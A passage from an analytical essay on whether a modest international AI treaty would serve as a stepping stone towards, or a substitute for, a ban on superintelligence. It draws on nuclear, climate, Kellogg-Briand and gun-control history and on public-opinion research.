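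The terms of the 1992 convention may even have made a stronger agreement harder to reach. The convention said that developed countries should take the lead, an arrangement that helped to bring everyone into the treaty but later gave American opponents their best argument against the next one. In 1995 the convention's members decided that the next agreement would add no new commitments for developing countries. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that limited American emissions without new commitments from developing countries in the same period.

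The negotiators of an AI treaty could easily make the same mistake. To win China's support, they might give it easier terms than the United States gets, or they might exempt military systems to satisfy both countries. These concessions would make governments more likely to adopt the treaty. But a stricter treaty would have to remove any exemption a country had received, and that country's rivals may refuse to accept new limits until the exemption is gone.

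### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

dvd, the reviewer who considered MIRI's treaty too weak, complained that its book never mentions the Baruch Plan. The plan is a useful comparison because it asked for the strongest measure first. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the supply of uranium. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give up its own once the system was working.

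The Soviet Union proposed to ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones before discussing controls. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The commission endorsed the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949.

The treaties that followed were much narrower. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste on a continent where no country kept nuclear weapons. It also let the countries with full rights under the treaty inspect each other's stations, a notable concession from the Soviet Union. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came in 1963. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections, while the five recognised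 nuclear powers promised only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. Nearly every country has since joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Asking for less succeeded in one sense, because countries adopted the narrow treaties and did not adopt the Baruch Plan. But if the stronger measure was international control of nuclear weapons, the narrow treaties have not led to it after more than sixty years. The world had fewer than 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986. The number then fell, mostly because the Cold War ended. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

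It also isn't clear that the narrow treaties became possible because they were narrow. By 1959 both superpowers had nuclear weapons, so neither would have had to give up a monopoly or accept permanent inferiority. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both governments, and satellites later let each count the other's missiles without inspectors. These changes would have made agreement easier whether or not anyone had signed the Antarctic Treaty.

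The Non-Proliferation Treaty also required the least from the countries that led its negotiation. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and they could agree on that while building more of their own. The United States and China might likewise agree to keep everyone else from getting powerful AI. Such a treaty would include export controls and perhaps inspections, but it would not bring either country closer to limiting its own AI systems.

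The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better example of a first treaty that led to stricter rules. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme despite belonging to the treaty. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a model agreement that gave its inspectors more information and access to more places. Governments had long resisted such intrusive inspections, and the discovery in Iraq changed that. But the treaty helped too, because it had already made the programme illegal and given the agency an inspection role that governments could extend. The wider inspections are still voluntary, and some countries have never accepted them.

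### Manheim's argument for starting early

David Manheim uses this history to answer people who say AI negotiations have to wait until someone knows what the rules should be. In his view, countries don't need to settle the rules first if they largely agree on the goal. They need to accept that they share a danger and that a treaty could be verified and enforced, and he says experts believe both. Negotiators can work out the details as they go, as they do in trade talks, where governments start with a general wish to trade more and then find out what each will give up.

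Manheim's main example is nuclear weapons. Most people agreed that there should be no nuclear war, and governments signed one treaty after another on separate parts of the problem, such as testing and proliferation. Manheim thinks the Baruch Plan failed because it tried to impose a complete solution before the parties had negotiated. His example of the opposite mistake is the pandemic treaty, which governments began to discuss in 2021. Negotiators did not agree on its purpose, and the result was a collection of different countries' wishes with hardly any firm commitments.

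For AI, he suggests the goal should be that nobody builds superintelligence until people are sure it is safe. Governments could sign a treaty without settling which chips to track or where to set the limits, and could update the rules when companies found ways around them. He doesn't mind whether this takes one treaty or several, but thinks work should have begun years ago because international agreements take so long.

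Manheim wants governments to accept the aim of the stronger measure at the outset and settle only the rules later. This differs from asking for a moderate treaty in order to get a ban later. He compares many existing proposals for AI treaties to the Antarctic Treaty because they deal with something other than the main danger. He says they may be worthwhile but aren't the treaty he is asking for. For the LessWrong commenter, by contrast, a treaty of that kind might be enough if it moved the Overton window.

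Manheim's argument is a good answer to people who want every detail settled first. The negotiators in Vienna didn't know which chemicals the world would eventually ban or what would replace them, and starting early did no harm. But a shared goal explains less than he suggests. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons, but they failed because they could not agree on who should go first. The climate convention also had a clear goal, so it is hard to see how Manheim's test would have predicted that the ozone treaties would do so much better.

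Manheim also makes the nuclear record look better than it is. He writes that nuclear powers have generally adopted no-first-use policies, but the United States, Britain and France have never promised this, and Russia dropped its promise in 1993. He does acknowledge that the world was lucky that nuclear weapons developed slowly for two decades. Twenty-two years passed between the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and someone who expects superintelligence within a few years can't count on that long.

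### The dispute over the Kellogg-Briand Pact

dvd also compared MIRI's optimism to the Kellogg-Briand Pact, and meant it as a criticism. In 1928 the US Secretary of State, Frank Kellogg, and the French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, invited every country to join them in renouncing war as an instrument of national policy. Nearly all did, and the US Senate gave its approval by 85 votes to 1. The pact had no means of enforcement. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935 and Germany invaded Poland in 1939.

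The diplomat George Kennan called the pact "childish, just childish", according to The Christian Century. Sumner Welles, an American official who helped to create the United Nations, blamed it for encouraging Americans in the "delusion" that expressing a wish is as good as acting on it. Brazeal quotes Welles in *Law, War, and Four Modes of Conflict*, a review that is highly critical of claims for the pact's importance.

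Those claims come from two law professors at Yale. Hathaway and Shapiro (2017), in *The Internationalists vs. the Realists and Neocons*, summarise the argument of their book *The Internationalists*, which they published the same year. Before 1928, they write, international law treated war as a legitimate way to right a wrong. A state could keep the territory it conquered and could threaten war to get what it wanted. Neutral countries had to treat both sides alike, so economic sanctions against an aggressor were illegal. When the pact outlawed war, these rules no longer made sense, and governments replaced them one by one:

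- In January 1932 the US Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, told Japan and China that the United States would not recognise any change brought about in violation of the pact. The League of Nations soon adopted the same policy.
- In 1940 the lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht advised the US Attorney General, Robert Jackson, that the pact had ended the duty of neutral countries to be impartial. Jackson used this argument in 1941 to defend American aid to the Allies.
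- James Shotwell, who had ghostwritten the pact, wrote an early draft of the United Nations Charter and began it with the pact's language. The Charter of 1945 prohibited the use of force and created a Security Council that could respond to it.

If they are right, a weak treaty prepared the way for much stronger law within 17 years. Shotwell hoped for something like this. According to the historian Stephen Wertheim, he saw the pact as a step towards American participation in a system of sanctions backed by force. But Salmon Levinson, the Chicago lawyer who led the campaign to outlaw war, supported the pact because he thought law could change people's habits without force, and that sanctions would just let powerful countries control the rest. The pact won broad support partly because it left the question of force open. An AI treaty could attract a similar coalition, with some members hoping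 it would lead to a ban and others hoping it would make a ban unnecessary.

Wertheim's comments appeared in *Roundtable XXI-15* (Jackson, Gorman and colleagues, 2019), a collection of responses to the book. In their reply there, Hathaway and Shapiro also report that states took territory by force about 1.21 times a year from 1816 to 1928 and 0.26 times a year after 1948. The area taken each year fell by 95 percent, from 295,486 to 14,950 square kilometres.

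Hathaway and Shapiro concede that conquests became only slightly less frequent between 1929 and 1948. Brazeal points out that another of their measures, the chance that an average state would suffer a conquest in a given year, rose from 1.33 to 1.8 percent. Their case for the pact therefore depends on their claim that other states refused to recognise nearly all the conquests made after 1928, and that the victors of the Second World War reversed them after the war.

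Brazeal thinks the victors simply took territory back from the countries they had defeated. If the pact had been the reason, Allied conquests after 1928 should also have been reversed, while Axis conquests from before 1928 should have stood. Instead, the Soviet Union kept Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania until 1991, and France gained a small part of Italy in 1947. Japan lost Korea and Italy lost Libya, though they had taken these territories before the pact. Brazeal also finds no evidence in the book that the officials who drew the post-war borders treated 1928 as a dividing line.

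Other critics say the important change came before the pact. An agreement of 1907 had already restricted the use of force to collect debts, though Hathaway and Shapiro give this use of force as an example of what states could lawfully do before 1928. The political scientist John Mueller, who contributed to the collection by Jackson and colleagues, argues that the First World War had turned people against war, that the pact only put this into writing, and that the world would have turned out much the same without it. Wertheim thinks the League of Nations changed more than the pact did. He also says that the pact was supposed to end war, not just conquest, and that outlawing war may have encouraged Germany, Italy and Japan to seize territory before it was too late.

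Hathaway and Shapiro reply that a change of attitude was not enough, because somebody also had to change the law. States had recognised conquests for centuries, and they see no reason why the United States would have refused to recognise Japan's conquest in 1932 without the pact. They concede that the pact could not have transformed international law without the Second World War. They also think governments would probably have restricted war some other way later if they had not outlawed it in 1928.

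The critics are more convincing about borders and the decline of conquest. The pact's influence on legal arguments is easier to believe, because Stimson and Jackson both cited it when they defended policies that the old rules would have made difficult. But their citations are limited evidence that the pact changed what they wanted to do. Jackson's government was already determined to help Britain, and its lawyers would have looked for another justification without the pact.

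An unenforced AI treaty might be useful in the same way. If its members had agreed that building superintelligence was illegitimate, a government that later wanted to impose sanctions on a secret project could say that it was upholding an existing promise. But the concession that another restriction would probably have come anyway weakens the case for relying on such a treaty. It also took a war that killed some 70 million people to give the pact's promise any force.

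### Shocks and the choice of cases

In every case here where the rules became much stricter, something alarming had happened first. Governments limited CFCs after the discovery of the ozone hole, widened nuclear inspections after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program, and adopted the UN Charter after a world war. Alarm alone was not enough, since decades of worsening news about the climate have not produced a binding global limit on emissions. Alarm led to stricter rules fastest when governments already had a treaty they could tighten and the cost of tightening it was falling.

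This supports a weaker version of the stepping-stone argument, in which the treaty does little to change people's minds but lets governments act faster once something else has changed them. If a serious AI accident occurred, governments with inspectors and an agreed way to lower a training limit might respond within months. Without a treaty, they would have to start by negotiating who could inspect what. But this argument depends on a warning accident that comes in time and does limited damage, and many people who want a ban on superintelligence doubt there will be one.

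Even this pattern may partly reflect how people choose the cases. Writers discuss the ozone treaties because they worked, while few people remember the conventions that set a goal and held meetings but never led to stricter rules. Three successes would be much weaker evidence if there had been forty such treaties than if there had been four. Even a high success rate would prove little if governments had adopted strict rules just as often on similar problems without an earlier treaty.

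Governments also choose which treaties to sign. Dugoua describes a standard economic model by Scott Barrett, in which countries reach environmental agreements only when cooperation costs them little. If that is right, existing treaties disproportionately cover easy problems, where governments could also most easily have adopted stricter rules without a first treaty. An AI treaty would be much harder to agree on, because the countries that would have to limit themselves most are the ones that expect to gain most from AI.

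A fairer test would follow every treaty of a certain kind for the same number of years after signing, and compare the outcomes with those of similar problems that had no treaty. It would also have to include drafts that governments rejected, which would be the most relevant cases for campaigners who expect governments to turn down their first AI treaty. Those drafts are the hardest to find because a treaty that nobody signs leaves few records. The Baruch Plan is remembered mainly because it concerned the atomic bomb.

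## How a first agreement can weaken the demand for a second

An AI treaty could make a ban on superintelligence less likely even if the treaty works as intended. Voters may turn to other problems because they think governments have dealt with the danger. This substitution effect is the main reason to doubt that *a*, the chance of a ban after governments adopt a treaty, would be higher than the chance without one.

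### Why demand falls

After a first agreement, voters may believe the problem is solved. Even if they don't, demand for a second can weaken because a campaign that has won something loses some of its urgency, so members leave and donors move to other causes. The people who stay may be too few to organise another campaign, even if the public would support one.

An AI treaty gives politicians an achievement. A minister who has signed one can cite it in response to calls for a ban, and has a reason to exaggerate what it does.

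Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may oppose attempts to tighten it as well as attempts to repeal it, especially if the cost of compliance keeps out new competitors. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported a 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, while some of its smaller rivals opposed it. The same law ruled out a stronger measure by denying the agency the power to ban cigarettes.

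Companies can also promote a weak measure before any rule exists. *Where next for behavioral public policy* (Chater, 2023) argues that corporations opposed to systemic change have long promoted measures aimed at individuals, presumably hoping that these will do little and that the public will mistake them for a real alternative. An AI company facing a proposed compute cap could similarly promote lessons in responsible chatbot use.

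### The public as a thermostat

Voters' demand for more can fall even if they understand the first measure perfectly. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compares the public to a device that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when the room is warm enough. In his model, the demand for more policy is the gap between the policy people want and the policy they have:

*R* = *P\** − *P*

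The public's demand for more policy, *R*, is the level of policy it prefers, *P\**, minus the current level, *P*. If *R* is negative, the public wants less. The change in demand over time is therefore Δ*R* = Δ*P\** − Δ*P*. Enacting a measure raises *P*, so it lowers demand unless *P\** rises by at least as much.

Suppose a scale of AI policy runs from 0 (no restrictions) to 100 (a halt to all AI development). These invented numbers illustrate what must be true for the stepping-stone argument to hold.

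| Situation | Preferred level *P\** | Current level *P* | Demand for more *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Treaty, preferences unchanged | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Treaty makes people want slightly more | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Treaty makes people want much more | 90 | 30 | 60 |

In the second row, demand falls by 20 points although nobody has changed their mind about how strict AI policy should be. In the third row, the treaty leads people to want stricter rules, but demand still falls because policy has moved further than opinion. The treaty increases demand for further measures only in the last row.

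A ban can still win even if a first treaty reduces demand for it. Suppose that a ban on superintelligence is at 80 on this scale and that the typical voter, who prefers 60, supports whichever available policy is closer. If current policy is at 10, the voter supports the ban. A treaty at 30 doesn't change this, because it is 30 points from the voter's preference and the ban is only 20 points away. But a treaty at 50 is only 10 points away, so the voter would keep it. With these numbers, the voter prefers any treaty between 40 and 80 to the ban.

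A mild treaty should therefore leave more demand for a ban than a strict one does, as long as voters know how mild it is. If they mistake a treaty at 30 for one at 50, they will prefer it to a ban even though it protects them much less than they think.

Wlezien tested the model on US federal spending between 1977 and 1991. Surveys had asked Americans whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on defence and on five social areas, such as health and education. He subtracted the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little", and compared yearly changes in this figure with changes in the money Congress approved. In the defence analysis he also allowed for how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union, since a greater threat would make them want more defence spending.

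A 1 percent rise in defence appropriations reduced net support for more defence spending by 2.70 points. This result is based on only 15 yearly changes, but it was slightly weaker, not much different, when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases. For social spending as a whole, a 1 percent rise reduced net support by 0.18 points. People generally did not respond to appropriations for particular social programmes, though they partly did for welfare. The model also worked less well for crime, foreign aid and space exploration, probably because people knew less about decisions in those areas.

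An obscure treaty about chip registers might go as unnoticed as the foreign aid budget, and so do little to satisfy or persuade the public. A treaty that the presidents of the United States and China signed on television would be more like defence spending, which the public notices. Wlezien also found that people responded to Congress's decision to spend but showed no separate response to the spending that followed. If treaties work the same way, demand for further limits on AI could fall as soon as the treaty was signed, before anyone had inspected a data centre.

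But the preferred level, *P\**, does not stay fixed. Wlezien estimates that the amount of defence spending Americans wanted grew by about 4.3 percent a year even when their view of the Soviet Union stayed the same. Wlezien and Soroka (2019), in *Trends in Public Support for Welfare Spending*, observe that American welfare spending has risen while the demand for more has stayed fairly level. If the public had wanted a fixed amount, demand should have fallen, so something else must have been raising the preferred level. Wlezien and Soroka look to the economy for an explanation. Likewise, more capable AI systems could make people want stricter rules after a treaty, but that would not show that the treaty had changed their minds.

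The thermostat model also fits some issues better than others. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, by Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner, argues that opinion behaves like a thermostat on partisan issues, which make up most of what pollsters ask about, but follows long-term trends on issues of cultural shift, as values change. Same-sex marriage presumably belongs to the second group, which could help explain why Vermont's civil unions did not end the demand for marriage. If restricting AI becomes an ordinary dispute between political parties, a treaty is more likely to reduce demand for stronger measures.

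### Offering people an easier option

An easy measure may reduce support for a harder one even before anyone adopts the easy one. In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published six experiments involving a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a "nudge", a measure that steers people's choices without forbidding anything. The nudge would automatically enrol households in a renewable electricity plan they could leave.

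Participants imagined that they were policymakers. In the first five comparisons below, some could adopt the tax or do nothing, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so nobody had to give up the tax to get the nudge. The table shows the share who supported the tax, with or without the nudge.

| Comparison | Tax alone, or tax first | Nudge also available, or nudge first |
|---|---|---|
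| First experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with a larger sample | 72% | 63% |
| Same, with the tax's costs emphasised | 46% | 38% |
| Costs emphasised, new participants | 45% | 26% |
| Same, but with a nudge about pensions | 44% | 44% |
| Participants decide on one policy, then the other | 61% | 43% |
| Same, with graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

The differences in the second and third rows could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is clear. The pension nudge did not affect support for the carbon tax, so people were not just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Considering the tax first also did not reduce support for the nudge. The policy school result is especially relevant to an AI treaty because more than half of those graduates said they had held a role in which they influenced public policy.

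The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope that they could deal with climate change at little cost. Participants generally rated the nudge as at least as effective as the tax, although it would cut emissions much less. Correcting this belief removed the effect. In the last experiment, 70 percent supported the tax when it came first and 60 percent when the nudge did. Support for the tax was 72 percent when the researchers explained that the nudge would barely reduce emissions, and 73 percent when they explained instead that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes. Neither explanation significantly changed support for the nudge.

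Campaigners for an AI treaty could therefore say plainly that it would not prevent superintelligence, and might lose little support by doing so. It would be harder to get governments to say the same after they had signed it.

*Costly Distractions*, a later paper by an overlapping team (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues), proposes another explanation, that measures aimed at individuals compete with systemic reforms for people's limited attention. If that is right, correcting voters' beliefs about a treaty may not be enough, because a ban also needs news coverage and legislative time. Stanford's *Why common climate messaging often backfires and how to fix it* (2025) reports that climate programmes focused only on personal behaviour can make people less willing to vote or protest.

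Other researchers have found little or no substitution. In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) showed lists of climate measures to about 1,200 people in Iran and Australia. Some lists contained mostly or only lifestyle changes, and others mostly or only government policies. Support for government policies stayed high whichever list people saw.

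Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, asked Americans to tick off the ways they already saved energy, and then asked about a carbon tax. In the first experiment, with 3,182 participants, the checklist slightly reduced support when the description emphasised what the tax would cost individuals. People who had just listed their efforts were more likely to think it unfair to pay more. When the description said that industry would pay, the checklist made no difference. The second experiment, with 1,599 participants, did not clearly replicate the drop in support, but pooling the two experiments gave a small drop of about an eighth of a standard deviation.

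The second experiment also produced the opposite of substitution among participants who explained how their energy-saving habits related to their values, identity and views of how people should behave. Of these participants, 57 percent supported the tax, compared with 49.8 percent of people who had not thought about their habits at all. This resembles one explanation of the foot-in-the-door effect, that people come to see themselves as the sort of person who helps.

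These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked different questions. Ghasemi's participants read about measures and Sparkman's recalled their own habits, whereas participants in the nudge experiments were shown both a cheap policy and a costly one for the same problem. Legislators who can vote for a treaty or a ban are in a similar position. But an AI treaty with inspections would be more burdensome than a nudge, so the experiments apply best to the mildest proposals, such as voluntary codes or exchanges of information. Sparkman's results also suggest that substitution would be weaker for a ban whose costs appeared to fall on AI companies.

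None of these experiments shows that a weak measure has ever prevented a strong one. Sunstein (2023) goes further and says there is no empirical support for the claim that systemic reform is made less likely by interventions aimed at helping individuals. That is too dismissive of the nudge experiments, although they measured only hypothetical choices. Cherry and Kallbekken (2023) argue that such interventions can make systemic policies more feasible, especially when governments design them as a single package. With AI, that would mean negotiating the treaty and the later limits together, so that nobody could mistake the treaty for the whole plan.

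### The treaty that moved nuclear tests underground

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a well-known case in which a first agreement may have reduced the demand for a second. In the 1950s, American, Soviet and British nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout around the world. An American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in children's teeth. Groups such as the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy and Women Strike for Peace campaigned for an end to testing.

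The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union spent years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on inspections. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted the right to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year and the Soviet Union was offering two or three. That summer the three governments gave up on banning underground tests and finished a narrower treaty in less than two weeks.

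The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed underground tests that did not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Its preamble committed the parties to seek an end to all tests "for all time", and Kennedy called the treaty a first step on a journey of a thousand miles. To reassure the military, he also promised extensive underground testing and strong weapons laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

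Roughly two-thirds of American and Soviet nuclear tests took place after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which still allowed testing underground. Underground testing was enough to develop new warheads, including small ones that let a single missile hit several targets. France and China refused to sign and continued testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

Meanwhile, the American movement against nuclear weapons shrank. In his article "From Activism to Apathy" (1984), the historian Paul Boyer describes how quickly the subject dropped out of public life after dominating it. In polls he cites elsewhere, 64 percent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 percent by the mid-1960s. Two of his explanations directly involve the treaty: people thought the risk had fallen, and tests they could no longer see or feel seemed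 less immediate. He also blames hopes for peaceful nuclear power, the reassuring complexity of deterrence theory, and the Vietnam War, which drew activists away. Relations between the superpowers had also improved after the Cuban missile crisis, so concern would probably have fallen somewhat even without the treaty.

The thermostat model allows a more charitable interpretation of this apathy. Many people had joined the protests because they feared fallout, and the treaty removed most of it. They had got what they wanted, and perhaps had never wanted a complete ban for its own sake. The disarmament campaigners had relied on this larger group, whose goal was narrower than their own. Fear of a new arms race revived mass protest in the early 1980s.

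A complete ban took another 33 years to negotiate. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but that treaty did not come into force until 1990. The United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999. It cannot come into force until 44 named countries ratify it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Still, most nuclear powers stopped testing in the 1990s.

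Defenders of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty say it made later arms control possible. It was the first important limit on nuclear weapons the superpowers had agreed to, and it showed that they could keep such a promise. Within five years they had also agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit and to stop them from spreading to other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty repeats the 1963 commitment to end all tests. But the Cuban missile crisis had given both governments a reason to want all these agreements, so it is hard to know whether the first one helped bring about the rest.

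The critics need to show that a complete ban was achievable. Years of protest had not settled the dispute over inspections, and Kennedy had to make concessions to the military even to win approval for the partial treaty. The treaty probably did reduce public pressure, but there is little reason to think that more pressure would have produced a complete ban in the 1960s. In the earlier condition, *a* was low, but *b*, the chance of the stronger measure if governments refused the first one, may have been just as low. The treaty was also worth having for its own sake because it protected people from fallout.

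### What separates a stepping stone from a substitute

The nudge experiments suggest that, to preserve demand for a second measure, people must be told specifically how little the first will do. Support for the carbon tax recovered when people learned, as they were deciding, how little the nudge would reduce emissions. Calling the first measure partial, as the 1963 test ban treaty did in its preamble and Kennedy did on television, is not enough. For an AI treaty, an official statement that developers could still build superintelligence under it would probably preserve more demand for a second agreement than a general promise of further steps.

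A scheduled review can reopen the question of stronger measures after public interest has faded. The Partial Test Ban Treaty had no scheduled review, and its members could amend it only with the consent of all three original parties. When other countries called a conference in 1991 to extend the ban to underground tests, the United States and Britain opposed the amendment, and it failed.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, required its members to decide after 25 years, in 1995, how long it should continue. The nuclear powers wanted to make the treaty permanent, and the other members agreed as part of a package that included a promise to finish negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996. The negotiators met that deadline. The end of the Cold War had made a ban much easier to agree on, but the 1995 decision gave countries without nuclear weapons something to bargain with.

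A review may achieve less when members can reject what comes out of it. The 1992 climate convention required its members to review their commitments at their first meeting, and in 1995 they judged those commitments inadequate. This led to the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified. The ozone treaty's adjustment clause was stronger, since a large majority could tighten the limits for everyone. An AI treaty could go further by lowering its training limit on a fixed schedule unless members voted to stop it, so that governments could not keep the mild version by doing nothing. Having the whole treaty expire unless renewed would be riskier, because a government that had lost interest could let it lapse.

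An institution can keep pressing for a stronger measure after campaigners have left. The Partial Test Ban Treaty created no inspectorate or secretariat to do this, and the organised group that gained most from the deal was the weapons laboratories. The body preparing for the 1996 comprehensive test ban has monitoring stations that detected North Korea's nuclear tests, which weakened the old objection that nobody could verify a complete ban.

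But an institution may want more work without wanting a stricter rule, and this is probably true of auditors of advanced AI models. A treaty body would be more useful to supporters of a ban if it also had to publish regular assessments of the remaining danger, because it could then raise *P\** through its reports as well as enforce *P*.

The history of the test ban also suggests that a first measure should not remove only the part of the problem that ordinary people notice. Parents worried more about fallout than about warhead design. Similarly, a treaty that dealt with faked videos and harmful chatbots could satisfy most voters and leave the opponents of superintelligence without allies. The 2026 dispute over whether to pace AI development or prohibit superintelligence involves the same risk, since a slower pace could calm the public without changing where development is heading.

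Concessions made to secure the first agreement can also make a second harder to reach. Kennedy won votes for the partial test ban treaty by promising the laboratories more underground tests, which strengthened the people most likely to oppose a complete ban. Governments could make a similar bargain over AI by guaranteeing not to restrict companies below a certain level of computing power. The companies would then invest relying on that guarantee, and could hold governments to it when someone proposed lowering the limit.

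## How the request itself can provoke opposition or cost credibility

A treaty can weaken the demand for a ban only if people see the treaty as a serious option. Backlash can start earlier, as soon as someone asks for a treaty or explains what it is supposed to lead to. This backlash can lower both *p*, the chance that governments adopt the treaty, and *b*, the chance of a ban if they refuse.

### Opponents who believe the argument

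Companies that would lose from a ban on superintelligence can also follow the stepping-stone argument, and the more convincing it is, the harder they should fight a mild treaty. Suppose a company expects the treaty to cost it 1 unit of profit and a ban to cost it 100. In the earlier example where adoption builds support for more, the chance of a ban is 0.20 after a treaty and 0.04 without one. The treaty's expected cost to the company is then 1 + (0.20 − 0.04) × 100 = 17. If the company instead thinks the treaty will satisfy the demand for a ban and lower its chance to 0.03, the expected cost is 1 + (0.03 − 0.04) × 100 = 0, and the company has no reason to object.

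Opposition would make asking for the ban directly the better choice only if it pushed *p* from 0.30 to below the earlier threshold of 0.0625. But a company that fights hard enough to lower *p* that far may also frighten legislators away from a ban.

Gun registration in the United States has met this kind of opposition. Filling in a form is a very small burden for a law-abiding owner, but opponents mainly object that a government with a list of guns could use it to confiscate them. Volokh found only two of his six routes from registration to confiscation fairly plausible, but the fear can win votes even if it is inaccurate. Some campaigners also confirmed it. In 1976 Nelson Shields, a leader of the group that later became Handgun Control, told The New Yorker that the plan was to slow handgun sales, then register handguns, and finally make nearly all private possession of them illegal. Gun-rights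 groups quoted the interview for decades.

Even when those groups did not stop a first step, they sometimes made sure it would not lead to stronger measures. Congress banned a federal gun registry in 1986. When it required background checks in the Brady Act of 1993, it also prohibited the government from using the checks to build a registry, and since 2004 it has required the FBI to destroy identifying records of approved sales within 24 hours. AI companies might make a similar bargain, accepting inspections on condition that inspectors keep no register of chips. The treaty would remain in place but lose much of its value as a step towards a compute cap.

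People who want AI development stopped are just as open about their plans as Shields was. The LessWrong commenter publicly recommended a treaty, arguing that it would make "more extreme measures" acceptable. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, celebrates how fast the window is moving. She writes in *Overton window shift amnesia* that a pause will probably feel impossible until it feels inevitable, though an international treaty is still a long way off.

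Critics have noticed the growing demands. Techdirt's *2024*, an article by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, contrasts the six-month pause that campaigners requested in 2023 with a 20-year pause proposed in 2024. It also lists proposals to restrict models trained with more than 10²³ or 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have covered some existing systems. The comparison is a little unfair, because different organisations made these proposals and none had won a smaller demand first. But a reader who sees them together will probably think that granting one request invites a larger one.

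Opponents also plan to move the window. *Progressive "Groups", AI, and Diminishing Returns*, on the blog From the New World, predicts victory over the "Doomers" and says the AI Overton window is due for a reset.

Keeping quiet about the goal would not help much, because MIRI and PauseAI have already published their goals. Negotiators might do better to let opponents influence the later step, for instance by making a compute cap depend on what inspectors find. Companies would then have less to fear, but the cap would be less certain.

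### The airstrike in TIME

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later he wrote in TIME that governments should halt all large training runs indefinitely and worldwide, including those run by militaries. He wanted governments to track every AI chip sold and to be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even if that risked a war.

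The next day, at a White House press briefing, a Fox News reporter read out Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die, and reporters laughed. Other people objected to the airstrikes. In *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar accused Yudkowsky of being willing to actually doom humanity to prevent a theoretical doom. Yudkowsky replied to critics that he wanted states to enforce a treaty and did not support violence by individuals, but Weiss-Blatt was still quoting his line about airstrikes at the end of 2024.

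Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the proposal itself is ordinary arms control, since states that want to stop others from building a weapon must at least credibly threaten force. But he objects to how heavily Yudkowsky and Soares emphasized the bombing in their 2025 book. He would have said only that governments should follow the standard arms control playbook, because hostile critics love to dwell on the bombing.

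It is hard to say how much damage the TIME article did. Yudkowsky gave a TED talk a few weeks later, and that September TIME put him on its list of the most influential people in AI. Nobody seems to have measured opinion before and after the article, so the evidence for harm is mostly quotations from people who already disagreed with him.

Yudkowsky's allies may have suffered less than he did, since in the experiment by Simpson and colleagues, radical aims hurt only the group that held them. However, the participants read about two clearly separate organisations, while a politician who opposes AI regulation has a strong incentive to treat Yudkowsky and the supporters of a modest treaty as one movement.

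An alarming request can also attract people to the technology it warns about. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* claims that warnings about superintelligence inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading AI companies by spreading the belief that it was achievable and enormously powerful. The campaigners are now persuading Western governments of the same thing. Any request for a strict treaty carries this risk, since the reason for banning superintelligence is also a reason for a distrustful government to want it first. Inspections would do more than warnings to reduce that temptation.

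### Whether a pause is bad politics

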